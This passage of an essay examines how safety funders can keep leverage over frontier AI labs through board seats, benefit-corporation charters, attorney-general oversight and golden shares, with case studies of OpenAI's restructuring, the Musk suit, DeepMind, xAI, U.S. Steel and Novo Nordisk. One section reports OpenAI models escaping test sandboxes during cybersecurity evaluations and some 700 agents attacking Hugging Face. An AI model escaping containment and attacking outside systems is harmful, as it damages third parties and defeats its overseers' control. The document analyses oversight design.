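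The other objection is that the money sped up AI. One of Moskovitz's critics compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract big investors. For a lab with no other money, $30 million would buy 30 draws and a 26 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.99³⁰). The same 30 draws would raise the chance from 63 to 73 per cent for a lab that could already afford 100, and from 95 to 96 per cent for one that could afford 300. The harm therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere.

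Moskovitz thought OpenAI could easily have raised money without the grant. He rejected the urn comparison because investors often back a lab for its story and smaller milestones. He wrote that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner, and he hoped the grant had slowed things down a little. He also remembered Altman's invitation to join as friendly, with no pressure to accept.

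If he is right, Open Philanthropy did little to speed up OpenAI, but it also had little to bargain with. A lab that can't replace a funder's money will accept more conditions, but the grant will also speed up its progress. Funders who claim that their money bought them real power without affecting the lab's speed need to explain why the lab gave them that power. At OpenAI, the most likely explanation is that its managers gave up very little control by granting one seat among several.

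Tallinn's argument about displacing careless investors has a similar weakness. If a round has more willing investors than it needs, a safety funder's purchase keeps someone else out, but that person can invest in a rival lab instead. The purchase helps only if the excluded investor would have used their votes or board seat to push for recklessness, and buying non-voting shares like FTX's doesn't displace any votes.

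Tallinn doubts that AI would have come much later without him, but he thinks one form of the criticism is fair. It draws on functional decision theory, in which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If a whole group of worried investors stayed out, a young lab might find it noticeably harder to raise money, even though one investor staying out may change nothing.

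On this record, a single board seat is worth taking if it costs little, but it is a poor reason to fund a lab that the funder would otherwise avoid. Two legal scholars quoted by Fried and Reiter go further, calling the influence of public-interest directors at firms such as OpenAI largely symbolic because these directors usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage. Toner's vote in 2023 did have an effect, but only because three other directors agreed with her.

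### Negotiating the seat

The funder's board seat should outlast its payments. Open Philanthropy's three years of funding ended in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It would be better for the seat to last until the lab stops training frontier models or the funder chooses to give it up.

The funder, rather than a named person, should hold the right to appoint a director and to replace that director at any time. Karnofsky's conflict of interest would then have been only an inconvenience, because Open Philanthropy could have sent someone with no connection to Anthropic. The funder should also be able to fill a vacancy without the other directors' approval. Willison noted that OpenAI's directors argued for more than a year about issues including who should replace departed members, while the board shrank to six.

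Information rights should require the lab to inform the director without being asked. Judging by the ChatGPT release, the clause on advance notice should cover any new model or product that the lab makes available outside the company, including previews and tests. The director should also have the right to speak to safety staff without a manager present. Karnofsky had a chance to do this on his weekly visits, but a chief executive can easily stop inviting someone.

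The agreement should say what the director may pass on. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware judge wrote that a shareholder can generally see what its director sees if everyone understands that the director represents it. A grant-maker has no shares, so it cannot rely on that presumption and needs written permission to receive specified information. It probably also needs an agreement about when it may warn a regulator.

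A lab may offer an observer's place instead. An observer attends board meetings without a vote, and normally has a contractual duty of confidentiality but none of a director's duties. An observer can therefore speak more openly for the funder, but the board can also more easily send an observer out of the room. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano is a full director of the nonprofit and sits on its safety committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Observing is useful to him because the nonprofit controls the company. A funder with no power elsewhere could only listen and object.

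A funder is most likely to lose its seat at the next funding round. Investors' agreements often end a seat once the holder's stake falls below a threshold, which can be set as a percentage or as a number of shares. In the earlier example of a funder that starts with 25 per cent, a 15 per cent threshold would end the seat in the third round, when dilution takes its stake to 13.6 per cent. A threshold set as a number of shares would not end it, because the funder would still own every share it bought. The funder should also insist that nobody can change the clause without its signature, and that the board can't grow beyond an agreed size.

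New investors may still ask the funder to leave the board, because they want a small board and seats for themselves. The funder can refuse, or it can agree in exchange for something that doesn't require a seat, such as a permanent right to be notified before each release. It should have that clause drafted before the funding round begins, while the lab still needs its signature to close the deal.

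## Writing a purpose into the company and finding someone to enforce it

A funder that gives up its board seat may hope that the lab's written purpose will restrain the managers instead. Founders will usually agree to include one, since it doesn't constrain them at first and most of them believe in it. Years later, when following the purpose would hurt the business, its value depends on whether anyone has both the right and a reason to enforce it.

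OpenAI has stated its purpose in a public charter, in the founding documents of a nonprofit and, since 2025, in the certificate of a public benefit corporation. The public cannot sue to enforce any of these documents. Large shareholders can sue over the certificate, and state attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's purpose.

### A promise to help a rival

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

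This promise would appeal strongly to a safety funder, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited it as part of a structure meant to favour a good outcome. But a court normally enforces a promise only for someone who gave something in return, and OpenAI made this one to the world at large. Most plaintiffs would also lose on the wording, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI, and would then settle the details "in case-by-case agreements". Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI's managers have little reason to conclude that their closest competitor qualifies.

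In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise, Euronews (2026) reported. It did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website that September, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a review by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. They found little public sign of how the company now regards the commitment. OpenAI has also revised its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely", according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

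A funder that likes a lab's published promise should have the lab repeat it in the grant or investment agreement. The agreement should also name an outsider to decide whether the condition that triggers the promise has been met. Otherwise the lab can let the promise lapse without telling anyone.

### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

The purpose in a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) certificate has legal force, but few people hold the 2 per cent stake that Delaware requires to sue over it. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it became a PBC in October 2025, so a 2 per cent stake would have cost $10 billion. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant would have bought 0.006 per cent.

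Stockholders who own that much are mostly large investors, and they rarely sue when winning would reduce their returns. In the student-lender case of July 2026, the plaintiffs wanted a better price for their shares. An investor who sued a lab for neglecting safety would be seeking a ruling that lowered the value of its own shares. A safety funder might do that, but it is unlikely to own enough shares. It could avoid the ownership threshold by having the company make the same commitment directly to it in the investment agreement, which it could then enforce by suing for breach of contract.

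It would also need better information than the statute requires. A Delaware PBC has to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. Since 2020, dropping PBC status has required only a simple majority of the votes, down from two-thirds. Founders who hold a majority can therefore remove the purpose whenever the board agrees, unless the charter sets a higher threshold or requires the funder's consent.

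When OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. The nonprofit's directors had that duty under the existing structure.

### The attorney general as enforcer

A nonprofit's managers cannot simply abandon its purpose and keep the assets. The beneficiaries usually can't sue, so the state's attorney general acts for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Delaware has authority because OpenAI incorporated there, and California has authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

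An attorney general has several advantages over a funder. The office doesn't need shares to go to court, new investment can't dilute its powers, and it doesn't lose its position when a grant runs out. But nobody can make an attorney general act. Attorneys general are politicians with many other cases, and they care about more than AI safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI begins by noting the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that the company brings to the state. Its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California.

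### How OpenAI restructured

In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap was supposed to weaken the temptation to release something dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit. The nonprofit's board remained in charge of the subsidiary.

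By 2024 OpenAI needed far more capital. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October, after news reports that a conversion was coming. On 27 December OpenAI (2024) set out a plan to turn the business into a PBC whose success would leave the nonprofit well funded. The nonprofit would have lost control and, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, would have had no more say over the company than any minority shareholder.

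Opposition grew over the following months. Twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

On 5 May OpenAI reversed the central part of the plan and left the nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2025) said its board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Jennings likewise credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. This explanation fits the timing better than any other, though both sides had an interest in giving it, since OpenAI still needed the officials' goodwill and the officials wanted credit. OpenAI did not concede that its critics had been right. Ten days later its lawyers wrote in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners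 had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

OpenAI still removed its profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. A safety funder could conclude the opposite, because a lab with many rivals is under more pressure to cut corners.

Delaware hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the new plan. California signed its memorandum on 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware issued a statement of no objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes because of the talks.

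The attorneys general succeeded where a former donor could not have, largely because OpenAI wanted them to let its restructuring go ahead. Investors were waiting for it, and some of SoftBank's money depended on it. A lawsuit by either state could have delayed the restructuring for years. For about a year, the two officials had the sort of leverage Open Philanthropy had in 2017.

### What the two states obtained

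The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's holding at roughly 27 per cent and leaves 47 per cent to employees and other investors. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This arrangement is probably better for the Foundation than the old cap if OpenAI does moderately well, and worse if it becomes enormously profitable, because investors' gains are no longer capped.

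The Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26 per cent stake. Class N gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. OpenAI can issue as many ordinary shares as it likes without weakening these rights. Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell its whole economic stake and still choose the board. They meant this as a warning to investors, but it is the main attraction of the arrangement for a safety funder.

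The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, agree to a sale or merger, issue more Class N shares, or create most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation can block changes to the company's governance guidelines, as well as charter amendments that would particularly harm Class N.

On safety and security, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help criminals break into hospitals, and fixing the problem would delay the launch and cost $2 billion. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $2 billion against the risk, but OpenAI's directors are not supposed to consider it.

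This is a much better clause than most funders could get, but it has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security", so managers could treat a disputed launch as a product decision and take the $2 billion into account again. Not For Private Gain also criticises the rule for not explicitly covering decisions such as lobbying. Second, the mission can support speed as well as caution. According to OpenAI's Charter, policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and the company has to be at the cutting edge. A director who sincerely believes a less careful rival will otherwise win can vote to launch without considering profit.

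The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards or stop a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

| The Foundation's power | Where OpenAI wrote it down | Known use by autumn 2026 |
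|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | Terms of the Class N shares | Two appointments in July 2026; no known removal |
| Require directors to consider only the mission on safety | The company's certificate | No decision that OpenAI has publicly explained this way |
| Require safeguards or halt a release | A Foundation board resolution of September 2024, backed by a contract with the company | Two formal requests to delay models |
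| Refuse a sale, a new mission or new voting shares | Approval rights that last while the Foundation holds Class N | None known |
| Obtain staff, research and models free of charge | A services agreement, under which the Foundation's view prevails in a dispute | Little public information |

California can take disputes over its memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in the rights of Class N. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

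But California obtained only a right to notice, with no veto. If the Foundation's directors decided to give up Class N, the attorney general would have about three weeks to find a legal ground for stopping them. The memorandum has only two parties, so a donor who thought OpenAI had broken it could write to the attorney general but could not sue to enforce it.

A mission guardian is a person or body that can put a company's mission above its investors' wishes and that those investors did not appoint. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI struggled to curb its mission guardians' power in 2025 because it had begun as a regulated nonprofit. A founder starting a lab today would know this, and Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. A safety funder that asks for a nonprofit parent should therefore expect resistance.

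### The same people on both boards

At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman, the chief executive whom both boards oversee. If the Foundation used its power to remove the company's directors, its own directors would therefore mostly be removing themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance", and directors who know the business well probably ask better questions. But they also take part in the company's commercial plans, and a Foundation director who thinks a launch should stop may already have voted for it as a company director.

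The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI added two more shared directors in July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read their appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

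Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the exception from the start. He serves only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He also receives all the information the company's directors get, including any further information on safety. A safety funder should want roughly these information rights for its own director.

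Both states required a second such director within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, a month before the deadline. This satisfies Delaware's condition, which calls for two directors who don't sit on the company's board. California requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this means someone who was already a director in October 2025 should have left the company's board. California may well accept Christiano, who is more independent of the business than most of the directors who would qualify under that reading.

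Christiano has worked on testing frontier models for the US government, and the OpenAI Foundation says that in his government work he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Open Philanthropy, which he once advised, would probably have chosen him as a director of the lab. But he owes his seat to OpenAI's existing board and to conditions that two states imposed, not to the grant.

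### Signs that the committee has used its power

When OpenAI restructured, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The best answer so far is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

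OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or equally that the committee has only asked for delays they didn't much mind. Only a delay that managers opposed would count as steering, and none is publicly known. Still, managers sometimes give way early to someone they know can insist, which outsiders can't easily see.

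A more serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

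This did not require a public release, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. The committee's remit also includes model development, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. A funder negotiating a veto should make sure it covers training and internal testing as well as releases.

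The committee may also lack the people to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have chosen his words carelessly. Either way, a part-time committee that relies on the company for information will find it hard to disagree with the company.

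Although the campaigners opposed the restructuring, they rate OpenAI as compliant or presumably compliant on most points in their review. Their main complaint is how much remains secret, including the committee's contract with the company. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but had not published the first by September 2026. According to Bracy, Bonta's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, but not what the investigation is about.

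### A donor goes to court

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose himself. He sued in federal court on 5 August 2024 over the $38 million he had given in OpenAI's early years. His two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. In the unjust enrichment claim, he alleged that the defendants had profited from his gifts at the charity's expense.

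Musk's lawsuit could have required OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's own nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts and undo the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that his donations had come without conditions, which would mean that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce.

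After a three-week trial, the jury reached its verdict on 18 May 2026 without resolving that argument. The first question on the verdict form was about timing, and the nine jurors did not go past it, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to sue. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jurors found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, so all his claims came too late. They deliberated for about two hours. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

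Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would encourage people "to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026).

The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose or whether a donor can enforce one. Musk was also an unusual plaintiff because he had a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives, and California's attorney general had declined to join his case. A jury might have been more sympathetic to a foundation with no commercial interest, but the foundation would have faced the same deadline.

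Open Philanthropy would have been in a particularly weak position. Karnofsky sat on the board that approved the for-profit subsidiary, so it could hardly have argued that it learned of the change later. A funder with a board seat learns of changes early, which can start the time limit for suing. It then has to choose between suing a lab it still hopes to influence from the inside and letting the deadline pass.

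Careful drafting can ease this problem. The grant agreement should state that the money is for a specified purpose and that the donor may sue if the lab departs from it, since courts have traditionally left such cases to attorneys general. The lab could also sign a tolling agreement, which would suspend the deadline for suing while the two sides are talking. The donor could also require the lab to certify every year that it is still pursuing the purpose, because a false certificate would be a new breach with its own deadline.

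A donor should also settle the remedy for a breach in advance. Courts are reluctant to dismantle a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a refund of $38 million would not have mattered to OpenAI. A payment that grows with the lab's valuation, or a board seat for the donor, would be easier for a judge to order and harder for the lab's managers to ignore.

### DeepMind's missing ethics board

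DeepMind's founders had more bargaining power than most donors. Facebook was also interested in the company in 2014, when the founders sold it to Google and made an ethics board a condition of the sale. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give this board control over any AGI that DeepMind created.

Google never published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, something like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. Senior Google executives would instead make up most of the board that reviewed DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI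 research group.

No outsider could enforce the 2014 agreement. Jaan Tallinn and the other early investors had sold their shares. DeepMind was a party to the agreement, but Google owned the whole company and could replace its directors. The founders were now Google employees, and Google was covering DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The founders could still threaten to leave, but they would have had to abandon their models and find another company to pay for the computers.

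They would have done better to finish setting up the ethics board, with named members and its own lawyers, before the sale closed. Early investors could have helped by jointly refusing to sell until this was done. A promise to create an overseer later is usually worth very little to a funder, because the lab will write the details when it no longer needs the funder.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

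Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had given up that status by May 2024. Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024 for abandoning its founding purpose, and he filed the federal case three months after xAI had given up its public benefit status.

xAI made no announcement. In May 2025, a year after the change, Altman's letter to OpenAI's employees still named xAI as one of the AI labs that had chosen to be a PBC. If a competitor with a large legal department could miss this, a small shareholder or a former donor could too. Only shareholders could have challenged the change, and there is no public sign that any of them did.

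A safety funder that cares about a lab's PBC status should therefore ask, when it invests, for a veto over any change to the lab's purpose, and the veto should last however far the funder's stake is diluted. It should also ask for written notice at least 60 days before shareholders vote on such a change. A lab that intends to keep its purpose gives up very little by agreeing to these terms.

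## Using a golden share or a permanent voting majority

A funder that expects dilution can ask for a golden share or a permanent voting majority. A golden share lets its holder block a decision but not remove the people who made it. A permanent voting majority is a class of shares that keeps more than half the votes however much capital others invest, so its holder can replace the directors. OpenAI's Class N shares carry both powers, and Anthropic's Class T shares elect most of its board.

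### Building the share

Governments have used golden shares to keep a say in companies they were privatising. The US government obtained its first in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Trump, who could legally have blocked the purchase on national security grounds, approved it on condition that the government received the share.

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant part of U.S. Steel's charter, which is a useful model for anyone drafting a veto. The company created a separate class of stock, Class G. Media reports cited by the law firm Cravath describe a single share that pays nothing and that the government cannot sell or transfer. A ban on transfers assures the company that the veto won't pass to a stranger, and makes it much harder for a bankrupt holder's administrators to auction it.

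The charter then requires U.S. Steel to get the holder's written consent before it cuts or delays its promised investments, closes or sells a plant, buys a competing American business, moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or lets its average price over six months fall below 85 per cent of a published index. The price rule is easier to enforce than the others because anyone with the figures can check it. A safety funder should look for similarly measurable triggers.

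The share also needs protection from the company's other shareholders. Except as the security agreement allows, U.S. Steel can't change any part of its charter without consent, "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". Any act without the required consent is void from the start.

The words about mergers close the gap that defeated the investor's veto in the 2019 Delaware case. Delaware law gives a class of shares a vote on charter amendments that would harm its special rights, but not on a merger with the same effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), a company planned a merger into its own subsidiary that would have eliminated its preferred stock. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the preferred holders a class vote because the charter included the phrase "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

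Finally, the charter has to specify who gives consent. U.S. Steel's charter gives that power to Donald Trump by name, or someone he designates, while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) points out that the wording is specific to Trump, although the White House said the share belonged to whoever was president. A safety funder would do better to name an institution, and a second one to take over if the first closes or changes its purpose.

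### Ways round it

A lab could get around a golden share by moving its business to another company. If a funder can veto releases by Lab Inc., the managers could set up Lab Research Ltd, transfer the next model to it and release the model from there. The golden share in U.S. Steel has a similar limit. It covers the American company but not its Japanese parent, and the law firm Weil notes that the government gains no influence over Nippon Steel's foreign operations. A lab's charter should therefore extend the veto to subsidiaries and sister companies, and require the funder's consent before the lab transfers or exclusively licenses a frontier model. Any parent company should sign too.

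New contracts can also weaken a golden share's veto. If a cloud provider already has a licence to sell the lab's models, a veto over the lab's own releases won't stop the provider from offering the next model. The veto has to cover the signing of such licences, because the lab may already owe the provider access by the time a model is released.

Managers can also take actions that a golden share doesn't cover, or wait for some of its powers to expire. The United Steelworkers union had feared that Nippon Steel would shift work to non-union plants. The government's golden share stops the company from moving jobs abroad but not from moving them to non-union plants in the United States, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026). The share is perpetual, but its power to stop plant closures ends in June 2027 for the Granite City works in Illinois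 and in June 2035 for the others.

Even a well-worded golden share fails if its holder gives in to pressure to waive it. A new investor might offer a lab $5 billion on condition that the golden share is removed. The founders, and employees who hope to sell some of their shares, would urge the funder to sign. If the funder also owned ordinary shares worth billions, it would lose money and strain these relationships by refusing. The veto is therefore safer with a separate foundation that has no stake in the lab and enough money for its own lawyers. The charter can also require the holder to publish its reasons for any waiver, and state that silence doesn't count as consent.

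### Granite City

The US government used its golden share within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop operating in November, but promised to keep paying them. The plant had made no steel of its own since 2023 and was processing slabs from elsewhere.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found out and called U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he wouldn't allow it and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Fortune (2025). Within days the company announced that it would keep supplying slabs to the plant "indefinitely".

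The White House said it had blocked U.S. Steel's decision to stop processing at a plant "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reported that U.S. Steel would not discuss that claim. The union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while U.S. Steel said it was in full compliance. The charter makes an exception for temporary idling, but nobody had to decide whether a plant with no work but a full payroll counted as idle.

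This is a good example of steering, because the managers reversed an announced decision after the holder objected. The timing makes it unlikely that they would have done so anyway. It is less clear how much the reversal cost them. In December the company began restarting one of the plant's blast furnaces and hired about 400 people to run it. U.S. Steel (2026) attributed this to customer demand and ordinary business planning, so the plant may have been worth keeping open.

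A private funder would have much less power to enforce a veto than the US government has at U.S. Steel. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* prohibits the purchase unless the companies keep complying with their security agreement, so Nippon Steel risked losing U.S. Steel if it broke the agreement. Lutnick's Commerce Department also enforces the steel tariffs that protect U.S. Steel from foreign competition. A foundation can only go to court, and a lab's managers will know roughly how long they have before a ruling.

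The government also had time to act. Lutnick intervened after the workers had heard the news, but the plant still had about two months to run. A lab can release a model on the day it announces it, and if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can take them back. A veto over releases therefore needs a notice period during which the lab may not release the model.

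In June 2026, Lutnick was asked whether the government had exercised the share in its first year. He answered "a little bit", and suggested that the two sides had mostly agreed. He summarised the arrangement as "noses in, fingers out", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He said that when a problem came up, Burritt could phone him or Trump and settle it in a short conversation.

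The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* considers this flexibility an advantage. Security agreements usually set fixed rules about what a company may do, whereas a company subject to a veto can argue to the holder that a particular action is harmless. This would suit AI, since nobody negotiating in 2021 could have listed the dangerous capabilities of 2026. But the holder may also give in to pressure, and outsiders have little to check when agreements are made by telephone.

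A golden share's effect also depends heavily on its holder's priorities. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Portside that the U.S. Steel share would give workers significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president, but was otherwise "a wild card". Labour experts also said that government review made it harder for U.S. Steel to change its investment plans when conditions changed. A lab's investors will make the same complaint about a safety veto and may pay less for their shares because of it.

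### Novo Nordisk's new board

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was Europe's most valuable listed company in 2024. A charitable foundation owns part of it through a wholly owned holding company, and public investors own the rest. According to Novo Nordisk, the holding company had 28.05 per cent of the capital and 77.28 per cent of the votes in November 2024.

Shareholders elect directors and pass most other resolutions by a simple majority of votes. Amending the company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. The foundation can therefore choose the shareholders' directors alone and block any change to the articles. It can't easily change the articles alone, because its 28 per cent of the capital would reach two-thirds only if less than about 42 per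 cent of the capital, including its own, were represented.

In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation and the board disagreed about how many directors to replace. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, announced that they had failed to agree and that the board would call a shareholders' meeting, "considering the Foundation's position and control of the majority of votes". Lund, his deputy and five independent directors would not stand for re-election, according to Novo Nordisk (2025).

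They left on 14 November. Lars Rebien Sørensen was elected chair at the same meeting (Novo Nordisk, 2025). He chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. As at U.S. Steel, the people in charge gave way before the holder had to use its power formally.

The foundation used its majority decisively against the board of a very successful company about a century after the foundation was created. An early investor's board seat or ordinary veto would probably not last that long. But the foundation also had a replacement chair who had run the company for 16 years. A safety funder with the same votes would struggle to find a chair that a frontier lab's researchers and customers would trust as much.

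Sørensen told investors that the foundation did not want to be so involved in the long term. BioSpace quotes him calling the episode "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want". Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, the Danish foundation that controls the brewer, was more critical. The headline of her interview quotes her as saying she would never do what Sørensen did. *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) reports her view that if a foundation has "red lines", the company needs to understand them. Safety funders could follow that advice whichever kind of share they hold. Managers who know in advance what will provoke a veto can plan around it and will find it harder to call the veto arbitrary.

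### Companies that are hard to sell

A permanent majority protects a company only while its holder wants to keep control. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school for children from poor families, has roughly 80 per cent of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company to diversify the trust's investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, and they abandoned the sale. Other shareholders could not have outvoted the trust, so the only check on the trustees came from outside the company.

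Some founders guard against this by separating the votes from the power to sell. In steward-ownership, people who work in a business control it but can't sell it for their own profit. One common version gives them 99 per cent of the votes and gives an independent foundation 1 per cent and a veto over any sale or change to these rules. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, made such an arrangement with the Purpose Foundation in 2018. Its owners gave up their right to sell the company or take out profits.

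The foundation's job is fairly simple, because it has to recognise a sale, which lawyers can define, and it gains nothing by agreeing to one. The founders asked for the veto, so at first they support it, but it will matter most when their successors receive a large offer and want to accept. A funder with a veto over unsafe models would have a harder job from the start, because it would have to judge test results disputed by managers who know the model better.

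### Limits on state golden shares in Europe

A government that wants a golden share in a European lab has to comply with European Union rules on the free movement of capital. The EU's Court of Justice has often ruled against such shares because they can deter investors from other member states. In *Commission v France* (2002), it rejected the French government's powers over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The court accepted that securing oil supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim, but found that investors could not tell when the minister would refuse consent. A year later, in *Commission v United Kingdom*, it ruled against a special share in the airport operator BAA, rejecting Britain's argument that this was just ordinary company law.

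Belgium won its case. Its golden shares in two gas companies let a minister oppose certain decisions about strategic assets, such as pipelines. The companies did not need approval in advance, the minister had to act within a strict time limit and give reasons, and a court could review the minister's objection.

These cases concerned powers that states had kept, so they would not normally prevent a private foundation from negotiating the same rights with a lab. The Belgian terms are still worth copying. Investors are more likely to accept a veto if the holder has, say, 21 days to object, must give reasons and can use the veto only for purposes listed in the charter. The deadline should start only when the holder has received the full test results, because otherwise the lab could shorten the review by sending them late.

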